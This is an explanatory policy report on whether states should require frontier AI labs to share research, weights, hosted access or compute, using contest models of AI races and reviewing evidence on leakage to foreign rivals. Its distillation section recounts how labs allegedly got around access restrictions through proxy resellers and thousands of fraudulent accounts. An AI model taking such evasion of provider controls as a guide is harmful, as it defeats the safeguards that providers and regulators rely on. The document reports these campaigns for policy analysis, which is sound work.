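# Domestic AI Sharing Mandates Under International Rivalry

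## What a sharing mandate is and the two races it affects

A sharing mandate is a legal duty on AI developers to give other developers access to capabilities or computing power. It is proposed as a response to competition among frontier developers, the few companies (often called labs) that train the most capable AI models. Each lab gains by reaching the next level of capability first, so each has a reason to hurry and to spend less on safety than it would without competitors. A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor. If the law required the leader to share, getting ahead would be worth less and labs would have less reason to hurry.

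States also compete with each other, and whatever a mandate makes domestic labs share with one another may reach their foreign rivals too. A state designing a mandate has to consider how it affects both the race between domestic labs and the race between countries.

### Four things a developer can share

Research findings are the methods, training recipes and experimental results that help a lab build a better model. Labs used to publish many of them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes how OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. In 2022, Google published scaling laws, which relate a model's capability to its size, data and training compute. American firms have since pulled back from sharing their most advanced research, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and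 China*.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has a copy can run and adapt the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes their models open-weight. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba often do this, while most of the top American models stay closed.

Most customers use the top American models through hosted access, which means the model stays on its owner's servers and the owner can cut the user off. The owner keeps the weights, but a competitor can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese labs, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar ones. Chan thinks distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

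Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. A lab's customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips, so compute that goes to one of these uses is unavailable for the others, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Compute that goes to one lab is likewise unavailable to other labs. Compute is also easier to police than ideas. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites earlier work that calls it detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that an authority can find it, deny access to it and count it.

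The first three forms make up capability sharing. The four forms differ in what the giver loses and whether the giver can undo them.

| Form | Does sharing use it up? | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research findings | No, copies are free | No |
| Model weights | No, copies are nearly free | No |
| Hosted access | Partly, since every answer takes some of the owner's compute | Yes, except for answers already given |
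| Compute | Yes, hour for hour | Yes, except for what the recipient has already trained with it |

A lab that shares its weights loses only its lead, because its own copy works as well as before, whereas a lab that hands over a tenth of its chips can do a tenth less computing itself. Some forms of sharing are also easier to withdraw than others. If a recipient (a developer entitled to receive what the mandate makes others share) is found to be passing material abroad, the regulator can end its hosted access the same day but cannot recover files it has already received.

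### The home race and the interstate race

Suppose a state has three labs, A, B and C. Lab A has the best model, B trails it by three months and C by five. The best lab in a rival state, R, trails A by eight months. The home race is among A, B and C. The interstate race is between the two states, including their developers.

Now the state orders A to give its weights to B and C. In the home race, the three labs draw level at once. In the interstate race, R is still eight months behind the best model, but it can now steal that model from three labs instead of one. If R gets a copy, the eight-month lead is gone. Had the state ordered hosted access instead, R could not have taken the model itself from B or C, though it might have posed as a customer of B, collected answers and distilled part of A's capability from them. Leakage occurs when shared capabilities or compute reach foreign rivals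 by any route.

The rival can also gain without any leakage. If the mandate works and the three labs slow down, R may keep going at its old speed. The important measure is then the catch-up time, which is how long a leader could stand still before the follower drew level. It need not equal the eight months that separate the two models today. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this point about the United States and China. They split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the like. A follower will slow when the leader does if it relies heavily on the leader's models, but not if it relies on its own resources.

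### How a contest turns effort into a chance of winning

Economists study races like these as contests, in which everyone pays for the effort and one contestant takes the prize. A contest success function is a formula that turns each contestant's effort or speed into its chance of winning. One widely used version, which Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, trace to a 1980 article by the economist Gordon Tullock, is

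$$p_i = \frac{x_i^r}{\sum_j x_j^r}$$

Here $p_i$ is contestant $i$'s chance of winning, $x_i$ is its effort, and the sum runs over all contestants. The exponent $r$ is decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. If one lab spends 20 and another spends 10, each has a 50 percent chance at $r = 0$, where effort is irrelevant. The bigger spender's chance is 59 percent at $r = 0.5$ and 67 percent at $r = 1$, which works like a lottery with one ticket per unit of effort. At $r = 2$ its chance is 80 percent, and as $r$ grows it approaches 100 percent.

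Decisiveness also determines how much contestants choose to spend. Let two equal contestants compete for a prize worth 100. The first expects to come away with

$$100 \cdot \frac{x_1^r}{x_1^r + x_2^r} - x_1$$

and it raises $x_1$ until one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. The second does the same, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount $x$. Setting the derivative to zero at that point gives $100r/(4x) = 1$, or $x = 25r$. Each contestant therefore spends 25 at $r = 1$, 12.5 at $r = 0.5$ and 50 at $r = 2$. In the last case the two together burn the whole prize, and on average neither gains anything. Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, notes that the formula holds only up to $r = 2$. Above that no pair of fixed amounts is stable, and there is an equilibrium in which the contestants vary their spending at random and still burn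 the whole prize on average.

A mandate that lifts a struggling lab into contention also adds a contestant, which can raise total spending. A general result in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that three equal contestants at $r = 1$ each spend about 22, compared with 25 each for two, but their total is 67 instead of 50. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy, researchers at the University of Chicago reach a similar result in a model of the race to human-level AI, where each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety as more firms enter.

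Models of AI races often use a logistic variant, which depends on the difference between contestants instead of the ratio. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, models a race between a frontrunner state and a laggard. When both hold back, the frontrunner's chance of winning is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$, where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the technology. A lead of 1 gives a 73 percent chance when $\sigma = 1$ and 88 percent when $\sigma = 0.5$, so less uncertainty works like a higher $r$. The numbers in these formulas are not measurements of real labs or states.

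### Why a planner might want a less decisive race

In an ordinary market, much of the effort that firms put into beating one another produces something useful. The worry with AI is that this effort displaces work on safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that each give up some performance for safety. The winner puts the technology to use, and its chance of avoiding a disaster that harms both states equals its investment in safety. In a decisive race, a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning, so a state can gain by cutting safety. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, though not for every setting of the model. In a plain-language summary, they add that at low decisiveness luck outweighs the benefit of cutting corners and the race is perfectly safe.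 They also caution readers against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

Laboratory experiments give some support for this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reviews earlier contest experiments, in which participants often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. Those participants were individuals playing for experimental payoffs, so this is only weak evidence about companies.

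Sharing could lower decisiveness because a lab that must give its results to competitors gains little advantage by outspending them. It could also reduce effort without changing $r$. Chowdhury and Sheremeta add spillovers to the contest at $r = 1$, so that each side benefits from the other's effort. With a prize of 100, each contestant spends $100/(4 - \beta_1 + \beta_2)$, where $\beta_1$ is the share of the loser's effort that benefits the winner and $\beta_2$ is the share of the winner's effort that benefits the loser. Without spillovers, each spends 25. If the loser gets the full benefit of the winner's effort and the winner gets nothing from the loser's, spending falls to 20. If both benefit equally, it is 25 again. In this model, sharing reduces spending only to the extent that it benefits the loser more than the winner.

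### The question in two parts

A state that wants less effort in its home race usually does not want to lose the interstate race, so it needs to know whether the mandate would give its rival an advantage or make the interstate race more decisive.

These are different questions, and the Tullock formula shows why. Let the home state's effort be 20 and the rival's 10, with $r = 1$, so that the home state wins with probability 67 percent. If leakage is worth 5 units of effort to the rival, the home state's chance drops to 57 percent, although decisiveness is unchanged. If nothing leaks but $r$ rises to 2, the home state's chance rises to 80 percent. But two equal states would each put in twice as much effort at $r = 2$ as at $r = 1$, and in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues a more decisive race usually brings a greater risk of disaster for both sides.

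Leakage could raise or lower decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when builders must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when everyone can see how research leads to success. If findings spread across the border, both states may learn what works, so the outcome would depend less on luck and more on spending. But if each discovery reaches the other state within weeks, outspending that state gives very little advantage.

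### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States leads in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest public models, and Meta and xAI are also leading American developers. China is the main rival, and its leading labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Using data up to December 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

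More recent figures disagree, partly because they measure different things. Chan put the lag at "several months or more" in April 2026. Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models, the kind Chinese labs favour, have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the smallest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*), but a performance gap does not translate directly into months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Four to nine months is a reasonable working range for the present gap between models, though the time needed to catch up could be longer or shorter.

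As of early December 2026, no state appears to require frontier developers to share capabilities or compute with one another, though this is based on a web search, not a country-by-country review of statutes. The closest recent agreement in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29. According to Gan, the accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. American policy has so far left sharing to the companies. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and proposes to get more compute to startups and academics by improving the financial market for it.

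AI labs do some voluntary sharing, mostly with the government. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute. Whether the labs cooperate with one another is less clear. Chan told Congress that they were starting to share information to prevent distillation, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which proposes a remedy for that uncertainty, says they are not working together to stop it.

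## What sharing does to the race at home

A sharing mandate can slow the domestic race only to the extent that labs hurry because of one another. Even a lab with no competitors would want its revenue early, and a mandate doesn't change that. Gan's model separates this motive from competitive pressure and contains the strongest formal argument for sharing.

Gan takes several of the model's inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes most of the others. The figures below therefore describe a hypothetical scenario, not any real lab.

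### Why a lab hurries in Gan's model

Three labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research, chooses how much to put into capability research, and serves customers with the rest. A lab that puts 50 percent into capability research finishes in 18 months. A lab that puts in 25 percent takes only about 22 months, because compute keeps growing and the slower lab has more of it when it reaches each later stage.

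Each month of takeoff carries some chance of a catastrophic failure or of losing control over the AI. Part of the risk comes from using a capable model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both as knowledge builds up. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the risks at that level. With Gan's inputs, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes takeoff safer.

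Against this, a lab gains from finishing early. Money now is worth more than money later, by 0.25 percent a month. There is also a prize for commercial leadership, and lab $n$ wins it with probability

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}}$$

where $T_n$ is the month in which the lab finishes and $\kappa$ is decisiveness. This is the logistic type of contest, applied to finishing dates. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, so that a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Labs that lose still keep some value, and the prize makes up half of what the three labs together stand to gain. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys all of it.

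### The price of a month's delay

Gan defines the hurdle as the amount of risk one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay, and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the takeoff. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. An extra month removes a lot of hazard when labs are moving fast and less as they slow down. Labs stop slowing when another month would remove only as much hazard as the hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

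The hurdle follows from comparing what a lab loses and gains by finishing one month sooner. Let $V$ be the hazard that this would add if all $N$ labs did it. Gan assumes that each lab contributes an equal part of the industry's danger, so one lab acting alone adds only $V/N$. In return it gets one month's discounting, $r$. (Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, and no longer the exponent in the Tullock formula.) The lab also improves its odds of winning the prize. When the labs are level, differentiating the contest formula shows that this is worth $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi$ is the prize's share of the total at stake. The lab stops speeding up when the two sides are equal, and multiplying both by $N$ gives

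$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, they all move together. The industry then takes the whole hazard into account and no lab's odds change, so the hurdle is just $r$.

With three labs, discounting gives a hurdle of 0.25 percent a month under the common rule. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the figure to 0.75 percent. The contest adds $0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5$, or 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the labs would if they decided together.

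| Situation | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 points between the racing risk and the risk under a common rule. If each lab instead first had to count all the danger its research adds, while still competing for the prize, research would fall to 3.1 percent of compute and risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that would close only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. Averaging over both orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

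### What complete sharing would do

If the law made every lab publish its capability findings immediately, all three labs would work from the same frontier. If lab A did more research, B and C would advance just as far, so A's chance of winning the prize would stay at one in three and the contest term would drop out of the hurdle.

Sharing also removes the other distortion. When each lab has its own frontier, a lab that speeds up can gain a whole month while adding only a third of the danger that a joint speed-up by all three labs would add. On a common frontier, its extra research moves every lab, itself included, forward by only a third as much as a joint speed-up would. The lab gets a third of the benefit for a third of the danger, the same ratio the three labs would face together. The hurdle falls to $r$, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without any limit on their speed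 (Gan's Proposition 3).

Other measures reduce the risk much less in the model. If one lab alone cuts its capability research to the common-rule level, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk is still 57 percent. If regulators instead make every lab raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs race harder, putting 75 percent of compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to about 54 percent.

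The proposition needs strong assumptions, though. Labs in the model care only about what they hold at the end of takeoff, not what they earn along the way. This is partly why they put just 0.06 percent of their compute into research, which is close to stopping. Real labs depend on revenue from each new AI model. The analysis also omits the benefits to customers and the public's losses in a catastrophe, so the pace that is best for the labs jointly may not be best for the public.

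Sharing findings would also probably not end the contest entirely. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several advantages of being first in AI markets. An early product collects user data that improves it, and customers who have built a service into their work find it hard to switch. Three labs with identical findings would still compete to sign up customers first.

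### When sharing is late or incomplete

The row for a contest half as decisive gives some idea of what an imperfect mandate might achieve, though Gan includes it to test the effect of decisiveness, not to model partial sharing. If partial sharing halved the value of a head start, labs would put 8 percent of their compute into capability research, takeoff would last 29.4 months and the risk would be 49 percent. The risk would fall by a bit more than a third as much as it would under complete sharing. It would remain very high, but the race would be 11 months longer.

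Delay is one way sharing falls short. If a lab may publish three months after a discovery, it has a head start of up to three months and part of the contest returns. Gan does not calculate how much, but the model's assumptions allow a rough estimate. Research capacity doubles every year, so the last three months of an 18-month takeoff contain about a quarter of a lab's total research. With a three-month lag, only that quarter is still exclusive to the lab at the end, and extra research gives about a quarter of the head start that it would give without sharing. With a six-month lag the figure is about 45 percent, close to the half-decisive contest. In a slower race, the same lag would cover a smaller part of the total.

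Even a short lag can matter near the end, because progress accelerates. When the labs race, the second half of the total capability gain takes only about three months, so a recipient who gets findings three months late would be working at half the leader's level.

Secrecy has a similar effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), which models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if the danger is low and restrain themselves, with no government involved, if it is high enough. Either outcome is possible in between. Under restraint, the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest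 capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that breaks it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

This suggests that a mandate is most useful in the middle range, where rivals could either pace themselves or race, and that prompt disclosure does some good even if recipients can make little use of what they receive. It also means that a mandate that lets labs withhold models until public release would miss the period when secrecy does the most harm.

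Labs may also keep some research out of the common pool, which gives them a private reason to speed up again. A law can list the kinds of findings that labs must share, but a lab can then move its best people to work not on the list. Gan's result holds only if the pool is complete. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read published findings too.

### How much depends on the assumed danger

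Gan does not observe $\kappa$, which measures how decisive the contest is. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research and that this carries a 75 percent risk, then finds the value of $\kappa$ that would make labs behave that way. At that level of risk, labs would race this fast only if speed brought a large reward.

If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a much weaker contest is enough, because the racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. The formula then gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.01, so a year's head start raises a lab's odds by only about 12 percent, instead of multiplying them by 2.5, as above. Removing the contest first now closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, and the average over both orders is 44 percent. Labs with no contest between them would still spend 5.2 percent of their compute on capability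 research, compared with 0.33 percent in the high-risk case.

A common rule still helps a good deal at this level, cutting the risk from 25 percent to 3.8 percent, and so would complete sharing. Partial sharing loses more of its appeal because it mainly weakens the contest, which now explains less of the hurry. Below a risk of about 12 percent, discounting and ignoring the danger to others are enough to push labs past 50 percent, even without a contest. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although these cover the risk from AI in general, not from a takeoff at full speed.

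The results also depend on safety knowledge growing with time. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. A state that imposes a mandate to improve safety therefore needs to ensure that labs use the extra time for safety research.

### Closer rivals can race harder

A mandate brings weaker labs closer to the leader. This could slow the race or speed it up, depending on what happens next, and several models give reason to worry.

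One concern is the number of serious contenders. In Gan's model, if the prize and the other inputs stay the same, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Two labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, while four put in the maximum of 95 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the University of Chicago model mentioned earlier, in which firms devote a larger share of resources to speed as their number grows. Above a certain number, all of them keep racing even though reaching human-level AI would, on average, leave them worse off. This is because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe but would give up its chance of winning.

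The effect of compute sharing also depends on the number of firms. In their model, more resources per firm always bring human-level AI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. In a summary of the paper, the Harris School of Public Policy explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms can devote some of them to safety as well as speed. A mandate that gives chips to a second or third lab could therefore reduce risk, while one that keeps many labs in the race could raise it.

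More labs do not raise the risk in every model. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the risk is highest with two rivals. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology, looser restrictions make the player stronger in a Tullock contest, and the loosest choice determines the danger to everyone. A player who goes further than the others is exposed to all the extra danger, however many rivals there are. But with more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest, so loosening restrictions gains a player less. If players value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and the contest's decisiveness is 3, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 6.7 percent with two players, 6.1 percent with three and 4.5 percent with five.

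The models give different results for adding contenders but similar results for reducing decisiveness, the reward for being ahead. Halving decisiveness cuts the risk from 6.1 to 3.1 percent in Polborn's three-player case and has a similar effect in Gan's model. This is a reason to judge a mandate more by how far it reduces that reward than by whether it adds contenders.

A mandate can also close the gap between labs without reducing that reward. An early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends, shows why this is dangerous. In the model, labs differ in capability, and each gives up some speed for safety. If they know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its chance of avoiding disaster is $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, where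 $\Delta$ is its lead over the second lab and $e$ measures how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be compared with disaster. With $e = 0.5$ and a lead of 0.2, the chance is 40 percent. If the state makes the leader share enough to halve its lead, the chance drops to 20 percent.

Choi and colleagues find a related effect for two firms that choose between releasing a product now and testing it first. Both firms are more likely to release too early when being first is worth more. They are also more likely to do so when their technologies are more alike, because it is then more likely that both products are safe and that the early one will keep its advantage. Sharing model weights may discourage early release by reducing the advantage of being first, but it also encourages early release by making the firms' technologies more alike.

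Distinguishing a single transfer from a continuing duty to share resolves part of this conflict. In the Armstrong model, a lab that cuts safety keeps all the speed it gains. The same would be true after a one-time handover of weights, because the labs would start level and each could keep the next lead it won. A one-time mandate could therefore easily make the race at home worse. Under a continuing duty, the labs would have to share any new lead.

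Bova and colleagues consider sharing the prize but not capabilities. Under a windfall clause, labs promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits from AI. If the winner gave half of its prize to causes that every lab valued as much as its own success, the effective $e$ would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and a leader ahead by 0.2 would avoid disaster 80 percent of the time. In Gan's formula, decisiveness is multiplied by the prize share, so halving the prize share also lowers the risk to 49 percent. A levy on the winner's profits would not expose weights or findings to foreign rivals.

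### Evidence from an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, gives some evidence on how people behave in a race like this. The experiment paired participants recruited online as rival companies. Each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front won 100 units of experimental currency, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

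The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In a regression that controlled for position in the race and the player's own last move, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Position had a less reliable effect. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version that left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect of a lead was in the opposite direction.

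The experiment supports the paper's title only weakly. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether the maximum risk and players' general attitudes to risk affected behaviour. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, and risk attitudes did not predict unsafe choices. They found the effects of copying and falling behind in later exploratory analyses. In the type of model they had preregistered, even the copying effect was weaker and narrowly missed significance.

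The experiment also never varied the size of the prize or let players share progress, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the results cannot show that a mandate would work. If the main pattern carries over to companies, a mandate that let labs see their rivals being careful might help keep them all careful, but one that revealed corner-cutting could just as easily spread it.

### What sharing does to research

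A lab that must give away its results has less reason to produce them. Economists have studied this problem for decades in ordinary industries. The standard model is by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms do research that lowers their production costs and then compete in the market. A fraction $\beta$ of each firm's research also benefits the other for free. At $\beta = 0$ all research stays private, and at $\beta = 1$ each firm gets the full benefit of the other's work. If $x$ is the research that each firm does on its own account, then

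$$x = \frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5\,b\gamma - (2-\beta)(1+\beta)}$$

where $a - A$ is the gap between the highest price that any customer would pay and the initial cost, $b$ is how fast the price falls as output rises, and $\gamma$ is how fast research becomes more expensive. With $a - A = 90$ and $b\gamma = 2$, each firm does 25.7 units of research when nothing spills over, 20 when half does and 12.9 when everything does. Complete sharing halves the research effort.

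But technology still advances as fast as before, because each firm also benefits from the other's 12.9 units, which brings its total back to 25.7. At $\beta = 0.5$ each firm does 20 units and receives 10, for a total of 30. In this model sharing removes duplicated work, and moderate sharing leads to more technical progress than secrecy. A planner may therefore get labs to spend less on racing without slowing capabilities.

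Gan's model assumes that the common frontier moves with the labs' average research share, so three labs that pool their findings go no faster than they would separately. This simplification matters little when sharing is complete and immediate, because labs would reduce their contributions until the pooled pace suited them. It matters more when sharing is partial, because labs still have some reason to race and pooling lets them go faster. The 49 percent risk in the half-decisive case may therefore understate the risk under partial sharing.

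Whether labs also set their research budgets together makes a large difference. If d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's two firms choose their budgets to maximise joint profit, each takes into account that its work helps the other. With the same numbers, each firm does 11.3 units of research at $\beta = 0$, 20 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 36 at $\beta = 1$. Whatever the other numbers are, cooperation reduces research when $\beta$ is below 0.5 and increases it when $\beta$ is above 0.5. A mandate with extensive sharing and separate budgets would therefore reduce research effort, while the same sharing inside a joint research programme could nearly triple it. The model leaves out the risk of catastrophe and any race to be first, so a joint AI programme might choose to go slower for safety, though its commercial incentive would be to do more research.

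d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to their article, suggest that general, early-stage research is hard to keep private and spills over more than specific, applied development. A sharing mandate would then mostly affect the detailed training methods that labs guard, since broad ideas already circulate.

### Competition can reward safety

Competition can also push firms to be safer, if customers care about safety and can tell products apart. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI supply chain in which one developer provides a language model and several firms build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may invest too little, because others get part of the benefit of its safety work without fully paying for it.

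A mandate for hosted access would put the leading lab in that developer's position relative to its rivals. If it made its model safer, the products its rivals built on the model would become safer too, so it could no longer win customers by being more careful than they are. Choi and colleagues describe another way labs may rely on one another. When two firms' technologies are similar, the release of one product shows whether the other is likely to be safe, so a firm may wait for its rival to release first. This could delay some releases, which a cautious planner may welcome, but it also gives each lab less reason to pay for its own tests. If recipients paid for access, the leading lab could regain some of its incentive to invest in safety.

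## Estimating how much reaches a foreign rival

A foreign rival learns from the leading state's labs whether or not those labs share with one another. A mandate is responsible only for the extra leakage, meaning capability the rival would otherwise have gained later or not at all. To estimate this extra leakage, a planner needs to know which routes the mandate widens, how much already flows through them, and how fast the rival could catch up with more or less help.

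### Five routes to a rival

Publication is the simplest route. If a mandate makes labs publish their findings, the rival can read them the same day. Findings shared only among labs leak more slowly, but a method that hundreds of engineers at three companies know is hard to keep secret.

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, but it still needs the chips to run it, which can be a real obstacle. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the Chinese lab Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for its open-weight model Kimi K3.

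A rival can distill a model without breaking in, using its own account or a resold one. Staff who change employers take know-how that may not be written down. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that China has tempted and coerced AI researchers into moving there. The last route is rented compute, which lets a rival train models on chips it cannot legally buy. If a mandate gave chip time to smaller developers, one of them could resell it to a rival.

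No state has tried such a mandate for frontier AI, so the ratings below rest on how each route works, not on measured leakage.

| Form of sharing | Routes it widens | What one leak gives the rival | Leakage risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings | Publication, staff moving | A method that the rival must still apply with its own compute | Certain if public, moderate in a closed group |
| Model weights | Theft, staff moving | The whole model, permanently | Highest |
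| Hosted access | Distillation | Answers that can improve a weaker model | Moderate |
| Compute | Rented compute | Time on chips, but no knowledge | Lowest |

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation has more public evidence than any other route, though most of it comes from the companies that complain of it. According to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, OpenAI and Microsoft made early allegations against DeepSeek soon after it released its R1 model in January 2025.

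Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese labs, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the labs used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

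More accusations came during the year:

- In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported.
- On September 8, the US National Security Agency, or NSA, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency. The news site MeriTalk reported that they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) since at least late 2024.
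- On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Foreign rivals could reach even the strongest American models. One of the distillation cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved a model from its top Fable or Mythos class.

The accused companies have been quieter than their government. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when the news site TechInformed covered the February claims. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. After the September advisory,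 China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American firms use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

Some of the doubt comes from outside the Chinese government. In July, researchers told the South China Morning Post that American officials had offered no evidence for their claims about Kimi K3, and some pointed to its technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic did explain how it identified the labs in February, citing internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but outsiders cannot check that data.

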